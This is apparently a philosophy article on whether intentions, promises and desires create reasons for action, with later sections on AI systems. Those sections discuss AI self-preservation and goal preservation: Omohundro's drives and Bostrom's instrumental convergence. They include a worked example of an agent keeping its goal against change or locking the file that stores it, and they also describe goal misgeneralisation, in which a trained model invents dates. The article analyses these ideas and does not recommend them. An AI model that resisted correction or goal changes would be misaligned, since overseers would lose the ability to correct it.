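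Brunero suspects that people accept the tie-breaking view because they confuse it with a harmless one. *Might Intentions Be Reasons* (2009), a blog post about his earlier paper, quotes his alternative, that we have a reason to do what would help us achieve a reasonable end "not because you intend the end, but because the end is reasonable". As on the predictive account, intending the end affects only whether this reason carries over to the individual steps. So after deciding on Portuguese, Mara has a reason to buy the Portuguese grammar and not the other one, and we can easily mistake this for a reason to prefer Portuguese. White thinks this account allows a milder kind of bootstrapping when someone has chosen the worse of two ends. His criticism does not apply to ties, because neither end is worse. Brunero's explanation seems to account for most of the tie-breaking view's appeal.

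### Promises

If Mara promises to wash her brother's car on Saturday, she acquires a reason to wash it just by saying so. Piller takes the philosopher Richard Holton's short statement of the bootstrapping objection and replaces "intending" with "promising" throughout. The result is obviously a bad argument, because people do give themselves reasons by promising. An objector therefore has to find a relevant difference between a promise and a decision. Two obvious differences are that Mara owes her promise to someone else and that she can't revoke it at will.

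Broome's explanation of promises suggests why it matters that Mara can't revoke hers. Everyone is always under the requirement that, if they have promised to do something, they do it. Once Mara has promised to wash the car, the past is fixed and she can't make it true that she didn't promise. Broome accepts a rule for such cases, that if A is necessarily true, and you ought to do B if A, then you ought to do B. So Mara ought to wash the car. Piller asks why we shouldn't treat intentions the same way. The natural answer is that Mara can still give up an intention, so the rule doesn't apply to it.

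But this can't be the only difference. Suppose a hypnotist has made Mara unable to give up her revenge. Her intention is now as fixed as a past promise, but it seems to give her no more reason than before to strike her colleague's name from the list.

Owing something to another person is not enough either. Suppose Mara tells her brother that she will wash his car unless she changes her mind, for whatever reason. If she stops feeling like it, she may owe him a phone call, but she doesn't break her word by staying at home. She is bound to wash the car only if she has given up the right to release herself.

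A genuine promise combines the two features. Mara can't release herself because she has given her brother the right to release her, and with it some say over how she spends Saturday. This meets the requirement in Cullity's account that there be more to her reason than her having said she would do it. Her decision to learn Portuguese gives nobody else such a right, and she can't give it to herself in the same way, because she could always let herself off. Promises show that people can create reasons by an act of will, but they don't make it any more likely that a private decision is enough to create one.

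### Which views the objection damages

The objection is most damaging to the view that every intention is a reason to do what one intends. On this view, either a patient can make a slightly harmful drug the right one to take by deciding to take it, or decisions give reasons so weak that they hardly ever matter. Schroeder's inference from ends to reasons has the same problem if intentions count as ends, and he is unsure whether they do.

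Scanlon can answer the drug case but not the pond case. Chang handles these cases better, because she thinks merely deciding which way to walk creates no reason, and her condition that given reasons have run out excludes the drug and revenge cases. But she does think Mara can make Portuguese the language she has most reason to learn by committing herself to it. Broome would find this implausible too. Chang can reply that the power she describes is meant to give people this kind of control over their lives. The pond and Paris cases do not show that she is wrong, because nobody in them has made a commitment.

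Dancy has nothing to fear from the objection, and neither does Raz, who lets only worthwhile goals activate reasons.

People can't adopt desires at will, as they can make decisions. Bradley can't give himself a reason to go to the party by deciding to like dancing. He could take lessons and hope to develop a taste for it, but that might take months and might not work. If it did work, the change in him would plausibly affect his reasons. The objection that a response to reasons can't add to them still applies to some desires, such as Mara's wish to talk to the in-laws, but not to Ronnie's desire to dance if that desire was never a response to reasons. For a philosopher who thinks that desires like Ronnie's are a source of reasons, Quinn's radio man is a more serious challenge than Broome's argument.

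## Whether having a goal is a reason to keep it

Dancy develops another argument from a suggestion by the philosopher Brad Hooker. It applies even to a desire like Ronnie's that was never a response to a reason, and it depends on whether Ronnie has any reason to keep wanting to dance.

Humeans usually say that people need no reasons for their most basic desires. If Ronnie has no reason to want to dance, it seems he may stop wanting to whenever he likes. Suppose he could do this by choice an hour before the party. His reason to go would then disappear along with the desire. Dancy thinks a desire Ronnie is free to drop this way could never have given him a reason to go. As Darwall notes, this argument starts from something Humeans believe, whereas Dancy's main argument starts from a premise they reject.

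### Reasons to act and reasons to keep wanting

Shemmer separates reasons to act on a desire from reasons to keep it, and his reconstruction of the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. If a desire gives no reason to keep it, and nothing else does either, then there is no reason to keep it.
2. If a desire gives a reason to act on it, then there is a reason to keep it.
3. So a desire that gives no reason to keep it gives no reason to act on it.
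4. No desire gives even part of a reason to keep it.
5. So no desire gives a reason to act on it.

Strictly, line 3 follows only for desires that have no independent reason supporting them. Mara wants to learn Portuguese because of her brother's in-laws, and they give her a reason to keep wanting to, whether or not the desire itself gives her one. Dancy's main argument already covers desires like hers. He needs the Hooker argument for desires without independent reasons, such as Ronnie's or the radio man's.

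Line 1 is trivially true. To support line 2, Shemmer supposes that it is false and derives an absurd result. Suppose Ronnie's desire gives him a reason to dance but no reason to keep the desire, and that nothing else counts for or against either. Then it would not be irrational for him to will the desire away, if he could. Doing so would remove his reason to dance, so he could knowingly get rid of a reason without being irrational. But Shemmer thinks that, other things being equal, it is irrational to will away a reason one is aware of. So if Ronnie's desire gives him a reason to dance, he must also have a reason to keep the desire.

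Some reasons seem easy to get rid of. A driver has a reason to watch the road, and she can lose it by parking, which may be rational even if she has no particular reason to stop. Shemmer considers whether desires are similar, giving us a reason only against keeping them while doing nothing about them. He replies that such a desire would not give anyone a reason to act either, because dropping the desire would satisfy the reason just as well. He adds that most Humeans want to claim more for desires than this.

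The driver's reason also has an explanation that does not depend on her, since other people's safety matters whether or not she is driving. A Humean who explained Ronnie's reason in the same way would need a standing reason to satisfy whatever desires one has, and Schroeder denies that there is one. So Shemmer's proof is most convincing against people who think the desire is the whole source of the reason. Someone like Raz, who thinks goals activate conditional reasons, can accept that we may sometimes give up a goal and the reasons that came with it.

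### Dropping a desire and satisfying it

Darwall rejects the Humean thesis, but he does not think the Hooker argument refutes it. He agrees that, for a Humean, practical reason has no bearing on whether someone should have a particular desire. If Ronnie lost all interest in dancing overnight, he would be just as good at responding to reasons as before. But that does not rule out his having a reason to keep the desire while he still wants to dance, since abandoning it would make him less likely to satisfy it. If he wants to dance tonight but stops wanting to at seven, he will probably stay at home.

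How well this reply works depends on what someone wants. Ronnie may want to dance only for as long as he feels like it, just as most people want water only for as long as they are thirsty. If he loses the desire at seven, he hasn't missed out on anything he wanted. But a father may want his daughter to be safe whether or not he goes on caring about her. He would have an excellent reason to refuse a pill that would end his concern, because taking it would put her in more danger.

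The father's desire fits Darwall's reply much better than Ronnie's does, but it has an obvious reason behind it. Dancy can say that the daughter's safety is the father's reason to refuse the pill, and that his wanting her to be safe adds no further reason. To help the Humean, we would need someone who wants something for no reason and wants it to happen even if he stops wanting it. Suppose the radio man wants radios to be on even after he has stopped caring about them. Dropping his desire would then make it less likely to be satisfied, but it is hard to believe that this gives him any reason to keep it.

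### Desires that support themselves

Shemmer accepts line 2 but rejects line 4, which he says Dancy does not argue for. He concludes that anyone who thinks some desires give reasons for action must also think that those desires give reasons to keep them.

Shemmer has in mind a restricted Humean view, on which a desire gives someone reasons only if she wants the thing for its own sake, is fully informed, and endorses the desire after deliberation. He follows Bratman's account of endorsement, on which someone endorses a desire if she adopts a policy of treating it as giving her reasons, is prepared to treat it that way in practice, and has no other policies that conflict with this one. She does not have to believe that the desire really gives her a reason.

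The desires a person has endorsed help make her who she is. So if they give her reasons to keep them, she has some reason to remain who she is, although other reasons may outweigh it. In one of Shemmer's examples, a man adopts a child because he has endorsed his desire to be a father. He then has a reason to be a father and to keep wanting to be one. Shemmer compares this to a community that gives a new member full voting rights. She will presumably vote to keep her membership, so the community creates support for its decision by admitting her.

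This comparison makes the idea less mysterious, but it also suggests an objection. A member's vote to keep herself in the community does very little to show that it was right to admit her. Dancy could say the same about a desire that supports itself.

Another worry is that people would have reasons to acquire every desire that would support itself if they had it. Shemmer replies that a reason to keep a desire need not be a reason to acquire it. Bradley, who can't stand dancing, has no reason to start wanting to dance, even if he would have a reason to keep that desire once he had endorsed it. People also would not necessarily have a reason to keep every desire they picked up. Someone might endorse a taste for sweet things despite worrying about her health, but she is less likely to do so if she has already endorsed several other desires that are bad for her.

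The theory is harder to accept when a desire is nasty as well as pointless. Suppose Mara endorses her desire for revenge because it fits her policy of never letting an insult pass. If she also meets the theory's other conditions, the desire gives her a reason to strike her colleague's name from the guest list, and therefore also a reason not to get over the insult. A Humean can say that both reasons are extremely weak. But getting over the insult would be best for Mara, and it is odd to think that her resentment counts at all against her doing so.

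### Wanting future pain

Parfit argues for line 4 in *On What Matters* (2011). Like Heathwood, he points out that every chain of desires must begin with one that no other desire supports. According to Parfit, Humeans can say that we have a reason for this first desire only if they say that a fully informed desire gives us a reason to have that same desire. He thinks this is shown to be false by the example of someone who knows exactly what a future pain will feel like and wants it for its own sake. Parfit finds it clear that wanting the pain gives this person no reason to go on wanting it.

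Shemmer answers that Humeans can explain why this seems so clear. Most people have a policy of ignoring passing desires that would cause them discomfort later. They would not endorse a desire for future pain, so on the restricted view such a desire would give them no reason to do anything, including to keep it. Parfit's intuition would then be right about most people but wrong about the rare person who did endorse such a desire. Shemmer thinks we should not rely on this intuition when we judge unusual people, because it was formed from such limited experience.

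This explains why we find the desire strange, but it does not remove the difficulty. We can imagine that the rare person has considered the pain carefully, has no conflicting policies, and meets the Humean's other conditions. It still seems that he would lose nothing if he woke up without the desire. Shemmer is right that a Humean who has the opposite intuition need not give up her view, but the example gives everyone else some reason to accept line 4.

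### Schroeder on desires without reasons

Schroeder rejects what he calls the "trickle-down theory", the view that a desire can explain someone's reasons only if there is a reason to have that desire. He rejects it mainly because of its consequences. In his own theory, Ronnie's desire to dance can explain his reason to go to the party whether or not he has a reason to like dancing.

Shemmer thinks Schroeder must still accept line 2. If Ronnie could give up his desire without being irrational, he could also wish away his reason to go. So some fact must count in favour of keeping the desire, and Shemmer suggests that the dancing at the party is such a fact. It helps explain why Ronnie is more likely to get what he wants if he keeps wanting it. Shemmer admits this sounds odd, but thinks people say much the same thing when they give a town's opportunities to dance as a reason to stay the way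 they are.

Schroeder could accept this conclusion without accepting the trickle-down theory, on which Ronnie must have a reason for his desire before the desire can explain other reasons. Shemmer suggests that the desire explains both Ronnie's reason to go to the party and his reason to keep liking dancing, so neither reason has to come first.

But Schroeder's definition of promotion compares an action with doing nothing. Ronnie normally keeps his desire to dance by doing nothing, so by that definition keeping it doesn't promote anything. At most, he has a reason to take a special step to keep it, such as refusing a hypnotist who offers to cure him of it. Shemmer would have to define promotion differently to show that Ronnie has a reason to keep the desire in ordinary circumstances.

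### Goal preservation in artificial agents

People who design AI systems face a similar question in practice, because they may want to change a system's goals after building it. In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that goal-directed systems would tend to resist such changes. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises his claim that an efficient system, whatever its main goal, will try to become more efficient, protect its goal from change, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". *Instrumental succession* explains that a drive in his sense is a disposition that need not be psychological, though critics complained that words such as "want" and "try" suggest otherwise.

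The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated Omohundro's idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. In the version quoted by Thorstad (2026) in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, achieving certain things would make an agent more likely to realise its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom thinks that keeping its present final goals is one of these things. *Institutional AI* (2026) explains that an agent is more likely to act in the future to achieve its present goals if it still has them then.

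This is the same idea as Darwall's reply to Dancy, that abandoning a desire works against satisfying it. Bostrom does not need to assume that the goals are worth having. He also defends the orthogonality thesis, on which an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines Bostrom's thesis using decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. He supposes that an agent gets its basic desires at random and asks what kinds of choices would be rational for it. He finds a bias towards choices that preserve the agent's desires, as Bostrom suggested.

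Suppose an artificial agent has the goal of producing a complete catalogue of an archive, and could exchange it for the goal of composing a hundred chess problems. If it keeps its present goal, the catalogue has a 0.9 chance of existing by the end of the year. If it drops the goal, the chance is 0.1, because a volunteer might do the work. The agent is good at chess problems and would have a 0.95 chance of composing a hundred. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

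| Choice | Expected score by its present goal | Expected score by the goal it will have later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the catalogue goal | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Switch to chess problems | 0.1 | 0.95 |

An agent that ranks outcomes by its present goal compares 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 with 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, and keeps the goal. It gives no weight to the fact that it would be better at composing chess problems, because it does not care about them now. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* explains the general argument using a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. An agent that cares only about maximising its present utility function will never choose an action that it can predict would change that function.

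"Never" is a little too strong, though the agent would usually keep its goal. If the archivists would switch off any agent whose goal was the catalogue, the agent might serve that goal better by switching to chess problems and hoping for the volunteer.

The last column describes a different kind of agent, which scores each future by the goal it will have at the time. It would switch to chess problems. If it could choose freely among goals, it would look for the easiest one to achieve. So we can't predict what an agent will do about its goals just by knowing what they are and that it is good at achieving them. We also need to know how it evaluates futures in which its goals have changed.

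### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. If Mara has good reasons to learn Portuguese and drops the goal on a whim, she may be making a mistake about which ends to have, but that would be a failure of ends-rationality rather than means-rationality.

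Southan and his co-authors think supporters of the convergence thesis have to rely on means-rationality. The thesis is supposed to apply to a highly intelligent agent whatever its final goals are, including goals it has no reason to have. An agent that chose its ends on the basis of reasons might well give up a worthless goal once it thought about it. Supporters cannot appeal to the agent's well-being either. A person might make her life go worse by giving up a project she cares about, but the thesis is also meant to apply to agents that have no well-being.

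Southan and colleagues' main argument is about when the supposed mistake occurs. Suppose the cataloguing agent drops its goal at noon. Before noon, it has the goal and works on the catalogue. After noon, it does no work on the catalogue, but it no longer has the goal. So the agent never has a goal while failing to take the means to it. They conclude that dropping the goal does not violate means-rationality.

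Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and that this can make it rational to keep the goal. The figures of 0.9 and 0.1 are therefore no objection to his view. He denies only that an agent is instrumentally irrational if it drops its goal.

Broome's requirement on means and ends helps to show why this is plausible. *An alternative norm of intention consistency* gives his full formulation, in which every condition concerns a single time, so it does not require anyone to have the same ends at different times. By this standard, the agent does nothing wrong before noon or after it.

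### The moment of choosing

The obvious objection, called the delay objection, is that the agent makes its mistake when it decides to drop the goal, because it still has the goal then. The objection is strongest when some time passes between the decision and the change. Suppose that at noon the agent arranges for a program to replace its goal at midnight. No volunteer is available, so there will be a catalogue only if the agent keeps its goal, and it will keep the goal only if it now intends to. Broome's requirement then applies at noon. Since the agent intends to produce the catalogue, it must also intend to keep the goal, or else give up the goal at once. It is incoherent all afternoon if it carries on cataloguing while planning to replace the goal at midnight.

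Southan and his co-authors agree that it is normally irrational to make sure that one will later lack the means to one's end. It would be irrational for the agent to delete its only copy of the archive at noon, even if it did not need the copy until the next day. But they make an exception when the means is having the goal itself. If the catalogue fails to appear because the agent dropped the goal of producing it, the agent no longer has that goal when the failure occurs.

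This reply seems to misidentify the mistake. An agent can be means-irrational and still achieve its goal. If Mara throws away the only grammar book she could get on Monday, while still intending to learn Portuguese, she is irrational then, even if someone sends her another one on Tuesday. She refuses a means she believes she needs, as the cataloguing agent does in the afternoon. The authors need some further reason to treat keeping a goal differently from keeping a book.

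Their argument is better when the agent drops its goal all at once, because there is then no interval in which it has the goal and plans to lose it. But a decision theorist may still object. At noon, the agent has two options, which score 0.9 and 0.1 on its current ranking. Choosing the lower one violates the standard principle that one should choose the option with the highest expected score, even though the agent will be content with its choice a second later.

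The two sides seem to mean different things by a goal. Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about. The decision theorist treats it as a ranking of whole futures, including futures in which the agent has come to want something else. At noon, an agent with such a ranking already prefers that the catalogue exist, even in futures where the agent no longer cares about catalogues. An agent might have a goal in Southan's sense without this preference. It could be like Ronnie, who wants to dance but does not mind losing his taste for it, rather than the father, who would mind very much if he stopped caring about his daughter.

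If this is right, Southan and his co-authors have shown less than they claim, but their result is still important for the convergence thesis. An agent that has an end and is good at finding means to it won't necessarily protect that end. The agent must also care about what happens after it has lost the end. Many agents probably do care about this, and such an agent seems irrational by its own standards if it chooses to give up its goal.

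### Agents with several goals

Thorstad mentions the timing paper as pushback against the convergence argument, along with papers by Gallow and Nathaniel Sharadin, but he does not discuss its reasoning. He himself criticizes the inference from what would help an agent achieve one of its goals to what the agent will do. His example is self-preservation, which may conflict with some of an agent's other goals, perhaps including respect for human preferences. So even if self-preservation would help with one goal, we need to know what the agent's other goals are and how much weight they have before we can conclude that it will try to preserve itself.

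The same point applies to goal preservation. Suppose the cataloguing agent also has the goal of doing what the archivists ask, and values this at 1, the same as the catalogue. They ask it to give up the catalogue goal. If it refuses, its expected score is 0.9 + 0 = 0.9. If it agrees, its expected score is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. So it drops the catalogue goal, even though it ranks outcomes by its present goals throughout. But if the archivists now tried to remove its goal of doing what they ask, the agent might have some reason to protect that goal, depending on whether it wanted to do what they asked even in that case. Thorstad's point therefore affects which goals an agent will protect, but the agent may still protect some.

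Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and he considers whether existing accounts can provide one. Ronnie's case showed why this matters. On Schroeder's definition, an agent whose goal is in no danger does not promote that goal by keeping it. The agent might promote it by locking the file that stores it, which is more worrying to someone who hopes to correct the agent later. If promotion only means choosing the option with the better chance, then keeping the goal does promote it, since 0.9 is more than 0.1.

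### From rationality to behaviour

Even if Southan and his co-authors are right that a system can drop a goal without being instrumentally irrational, it doesn't follow that AI systems will let people change their goals. A system can also keep its goal without being irrational, and if training has disposed it to resist changes, it will resist them whether or not rationality requires it to. Omohundro's drives were dispositions of this kind. An engineer who has to modify the cataloguing agent therefore has little assurance that it will cooperate, even knowing that cooperating would not be irrational.

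Conversely, if rationality did require agents to preserve their goals, a particular system might still fail to do so, because it did not foresee that an update would change its goals or because nothing in its training had led it to evaluate such changes. Gallow's result is about agents with random desires, but developers train systems for particular purposes, so the systems' goals are not a random sample. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related criticism of formal results about shutdown, arguing that we learn little about how an agent will behave from knowing what would happen under most variations of its value function.

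The engineer would do better to find out how this agent evaluates a future in which it has a different goal, and whether anything it cares about favours accepting the change. Researchers have begun to test how firmly existing models hold on to their goals, and philosophical arguments about rationality can't replace those tests.

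## Whether an AI system's learned objectives give it reasons

In the examples so far, the cataloguing agent simply had a goal. Real systems get their objectives from training, and developers don't write them in directly. Suppose the archivists want a system that drafts catalogue entries for old letters, so that readers can find what they need. They start with a language model trained on a huge collection of documents to predict the next piece of text. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) sets out the usual steps. People compare draft entries and say which they prefer, and a separate "reward model" learns to predict these judgements by giving each draft a single score. An algorithm then adjusts the language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring drafts more likely.

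Suppose the model is equally likely to write a draft of a certain letter that scores 8 and one that scores 4. Its expected score is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. If the adjustments raise the probability of the better draft to 0.9, the expected score rises to 7.6. After many such adjustments, the model tends to write the kind of draft that people liked. Its learned objective is what it now tends to pursue. Sekatskaya (2026) points out in *Against Coercion* that engineers write the algorithm that adjusts the model, but not the concepts and rules the model ends up with.

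The result may not be what the archivists wanted. Suppose every letter they used in training had a date. A model that records only what the letter shows and a model that fills in every box on the form would have written the same entries and got the same scores. Given an undated letter, the first would leave the date blank and the second would make one up. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Behaviour in training fits several possible goals, and only new situations show which one the system has learned.

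### Three questions

We can ask whether a learned objective explains what a system does, whether the system treats anything as a reason, and whether anything is a normative reason for it. If the box-filling model dates an undated letter to 1911, its tendency to fill in boxes helps explain why. A vase's fragility likewise helps explain why it broke, but the vase had no reason to break. The model would have a motivating reason only if it wrote "1911" because of something it took to favour doing so. Even then, what it took to be a reason might not be a normative one, since an empty box is not a good reason to invent a date.

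People can have normative reasons they don't know about, as Bernie does with his glass of gasoline. But it is hard to see how something that can't respond to reasons at all could have any. A shelf about to collapse onto the letters has no reason to stay up, though the archivists have a reason to prop it up.

The archivists also had reasons of their own for training the model, such as the time readers were wasting. The training scores recorded which drafts people preferred, but not why a catalogue was worth having. When Mara forgets in March why she chose Portuguese, she has lost track of a reason she once acted on, whereas the model may never have had access to the archivists' reasons.

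A reason to give a system an objective is not necessarily a reason to pursue that objective. Safety researchers sometimes train models to misbehave so that they can study them. The knowledge they hope to gain is a reason to give the model a bad objective, but it doesn't count in favour of the bad behaviour. Similarly, wanting to get to sleep gave Mara a reason to decide to learn Portuguese, but no reason to learn it.

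### Responding to the reasons behind an objective

Dancy's argument extends easily to AI systems if they can respond to reasons. If a system records dates accurately because this helps readers, then helping readers is its reason, and its learned objective adds no further reason. If it just has a tendency to fill in boxes, the tendency is like an urge and gives it no reason to invent a date. Either way, training does not create a reason by producing an objective.

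So a philosopher who agrees with Dancy would want to know whether the model's behaviour depends on what makes the catalogue worth having. The archivists could tell the model that invented dates are misleading readers, without telling it to do anything, and see whether it stops inventing them. If it did, that would be some evidence that it responds to the right consideration. But a thermostat also changes its behaviour when circumstances change, so we need an account of what more is involved in responding to a consideration.

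In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer start by distinguishing an object's dispositions from an agent's abilities. A glass is fragile because of its molecular structure, not because of anything it did. A dog learns to sit on command by practising and adjusting its behaviour in response to feedback. Following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, they also distinguish habits, such as reciting the alphabet, from skills, such as mountaineering. A skilled climber can adapt to conditions she has never met. Reasons govern what she does, whereas behaviour can also conform to reasons without being governed by them.

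On this classification, a chess program that follows fixed rules has only an object's dispositions. It will never develop an answer to a strategy that keeps beating it. Systems that learn by reinforcement acquire their tendencies through feedback, so Kasirzadeh and McGeer think these systems have something closer to an agent's abilities. They call these abilities "blended" because they also differ from human ones. A trained system does not lose its skills when it stops practising, and developers can copy everything it has learned into another system.

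This is a real difference between the two kinds of system, but it may not show that either is an agent. Kasirzadeh and McGeer describe practice as intentionally attempting something and then improving on the attempt. A reinforcement learner starts with random trials, and it isn't obvious that these are attempts in the same sense. The archive's model may also have fixed parameters once it is in use, whereas Ryle thought that a skilled person is still learning. Kasirzadeh and McGeer leave open whether advanced systems respond to reasons, though they suspect that responding to reasons differs from mere sensitivity only in degree.

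Sekatskaya is more confident, and argues that current models already show weak reasons-responsiveness, a term she takes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent is weakly responsive if there is some alternative situation in which it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it, even if it doesn't always do what it has most reason to do. Sekatskaya gives the example of having to assess a friend's mediocre novel, when complete honesty would be unkind and no exact rule determines how much to say. Models constantly have to find compromises of this kind because developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

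Sekatskaya's argument relies on functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. She thinks people who dismiss language models as mere text predictors confuse the training objective with the mechanism that achieves it. The best way to predict what people write about the world might be to form a model of the world. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from a system's training objective alone that it understands nothing. It doesn't establish which mechanism a given system has, and for that she relies on research into what happens inside these models.

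Weak responsiveness is a low standard, but it requires the system to recognise a reason, which is hard to test. Suppose the archive's model leaves the date blank whenever the form includes the words "if known". It might recognise that not knowing the date is a reason to leave the box empty, or it might have learned that those words usually go with empty boxes. Sekatskaya also asks why a system that can respond to its users' reasons couldn't respond to its own. But a salesman can be very good at seeing a customer's reasons for buying a car, and we can't infer from this what reasons he has himself.

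Sekatskaya thinks current models respond to reasons but are not full agents, which would also need a lasting memory and a stable character. Suppose she is right that they respond to reasons, and Dancy is right about where reasons come from. Then even the box-filling model has a reason not to invent dates, because they would mislead readers. Its training has made it worse at responding to this reason but has not given it a reason to invent dates.

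### Desires as dispositions

On the desire-based view, a learned objective could affect a system's reasons if it is a desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some existing systems probably have desires. They focus on language agents, which combine a language model with text files that record the agent's observations, plans and goals. In 2023, Park and colleagues put agents like this in a simulated town called Smallville. One had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, so it invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into its plans.

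According to a popular theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner seems to fit this description. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reach the same conclusion on the theory that to have desires is to behave in ways that make sense in light of them. They also consider the theory that desires are internal representations with the right causal powers. The party planner easily meets this condition, because its goal is written in English in a file that affects what it does.

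Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that language agents may not have desires on some theories of desire. On the hedonic theory, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so a system that can't be conscious may be unable to want anything. They doubt this theory because they can imagine someone who acts from duty without any pleasure. Another theory defines desire by its role in the human mind, as described by psychology, and language agents may be too unlike us to have desires in that sense.

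The archive's model is a harder case than the party planner, since nobody wrote its objective in a file. If desires are just dispositions, this doesn't matter. If they are representations, the model wants full boxes only if something inside it represents them as its goal, and a model could tend to fill in boxes without any such representation.

Even if a system has desires, it doesn't follow that they give it reasons. Quinn's radio man, for example, has a disposition that seems to give him no reason at all. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss such cases, but their argument is about wellbeing. They are considering Heathwood's view that a desire contributes to someone's wellbeing only if she is genuinely attracted to its object. They suggest that an agent might be genuinely attracted to an action if it became disposed to do it by reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals, but not if the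 disposition came from addiction or rote habit.

This works for the party planner's invitations, which the agent sent for the sake of the party. But it doesn't explain how the agent could be genuinely attracted to the party itself, because the party is a basic goal, and an agent doesn't arrive at its basic goals by reasoning about how to achieve them. So it doesn't answer Quinn's doubt about the radio man.

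Schroeder's theory doesn't require genuine attraction. If the agent desires the party, a neighbour's being free that evening is a reason for it to invite him. But if the archive's model desires to fill in boxes, an empty box is a reason for it to invent a date, although perhaps a very weak one. And if someone wrote into the party planner's file that it wanted every radio in Smallville to be on, its reasons would change as soon as its desires did. A supporter can reply that a hypnotist might change a person's reasons in the same way, but I find it hard to believe that reasons would change like this in either case.

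If these systems have wellbeing, people may have reasons to take their desires into account. Dancy allowed something similar when he said that a person's desires might be a source of reasons for others but not for her.

### Sampling and commitment

A voluntarist shouldn't think that training creates reasons for a system, because the system doesn't adopt its learned objective by an act of will. The objective results from an algorithm changing the system's parameters. On Chang's view, the system would have to commit itself to the objective afterwards for it to give the system reasons. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that current language models can't make such a commitment.

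When a model writes, it calculates a probability for every word or part of a word that might come next, then usually picks one by a random draw, called sampling. Suppose someone asks a model which language it would learn, and it gives "Portuguese" and "Polish" a probability of 0.5 each. If the draw produces "Portuguese", this is more like tossing a coin than like Mara's decision on Sunday night, and on Chang's view tossing a coin isn't enough to create a reason.

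Keshet is right that randomness is not choice, but developers can also set a model to take the most probable word every time, so his argument has to rest on what he thinks commitment requires. In his view, it requires thoughts that are about things for the one who has them, as a person's are, unlike a thermometer's reading, which is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. It also requires the ability to regard one's actions as one's own. He argues that language models have neither, because they only learn statistical relations between symbols. He concludes that they can't be morally responsible for anything. If he is right, they also can't create reasons by committing themselves.

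A description of how the model computes its output isn't enough to show what the model lacks. A complete description of Mara's neurons wouldn't mention commitment either, and we don't conclude that she can't commit herself. Keshet also describes training as learning to predict the next word, which leaves out the later stage when people's preferences shape the model. Sekatskaya would say that Keshet confuses what training rewards with the mechanism it produces. Still, a functionalist has to identify something in the model that functions as a commitment. A model's writing "I am committed to accuracy" is poor evidence of this, since the model learned from text in which many people wrote such sentences.

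In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) agrees that a commitment is more than a disposition. Someone committed to a norm is prepared to criticise herself when she fails to live up to it, and her commitment gives her reasons. But he thinks we won't be able to identify beliefs and desires inside AI systems for the foreseeable future, so he proposes testing their behaviour for a capacity he calls meta-reflection. A system has this capacity if, when its internal limits change, it changes how it thinks so that it still pursues its aim as well as it can. For example, if the archivists halved the model's working memory, it might start keeping short notes instead of comparing dozens of letters at once.

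According to Fleig-Goldstein, a system has a commitment if and only if it has this capacity. Testing for the capacity seems a good way to judge how resourcefully a system pursues an aim. But an addict might become very inventive about getting a drug as his memory and concentration fail, while wishing he had never tried it. He would seem to pass the test without being committed to taking the drug. Even a system that passed might have no new reason to pursue its aim. Philosophers who reject voluntarism accept that people commit themselves to things, and deny only that this gives them extra reasons.

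### Plans that clash

Coherence requirements apply to a system only if it has intentions that can clash. Language agents are good candidates, because they make a plan each day, store it and can revise it as things happen. Something seems to have gone wrong if the party planner intends to hold its party in the café and has a note that it must book the café by noon, but plans to spend the whole morning at the library.

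But two sentences in a file can conflict without anybody being irrational. The planner would be incoherent only if it were settled on both the party and the morning at the library, meaning that both plans guide what it does next. It should also tend to revise one of them when it detects the conflict. The Smallville agents do at least some of this.

The plans must also belong to the same agent, which is harder to establish for AI systems than for people because one language model can take part in thousands of conversations at once. Sekatskaya adopts Beckmann and Butlin's proposal that the best candidate for a subject is the "virtual instance", which exists within a single conversation, rather than the stored parameters or the hardware. If that is right, a model that plans to arrange the letters by date in one conversation and by author in another is no more incoherent than two archivists with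 different plans.

Even incoherence would not give a system a reason to pursue its objective, at least on the wide reading. If the archive's model intends to date every letter and realises that it can do so only by guessing, it can become coherent by giving up that intention.

### Limits and prices

Sarma's argument would rule out much of this for systems trained with human feedback. Sarma holds that a norm governs a system only if the system treats it as a limit that it won't trade away for anything else, and can stop when it is about to cross that limit. For example, a pilot whose instruments contradict each other overrides the autopilot because it would be wrong to go on, not because stopping has a higher expected score. Sarma claims that maximising a single score determines everything an optimisation-based system does. If accuracy is worth 100 points to such a system, it will give up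 accuracy whenever doing so brings 101 points of user satisfaction. On this view, penalties don't help because they only change how much user satisfaction it takes for the system to give up accuracy.

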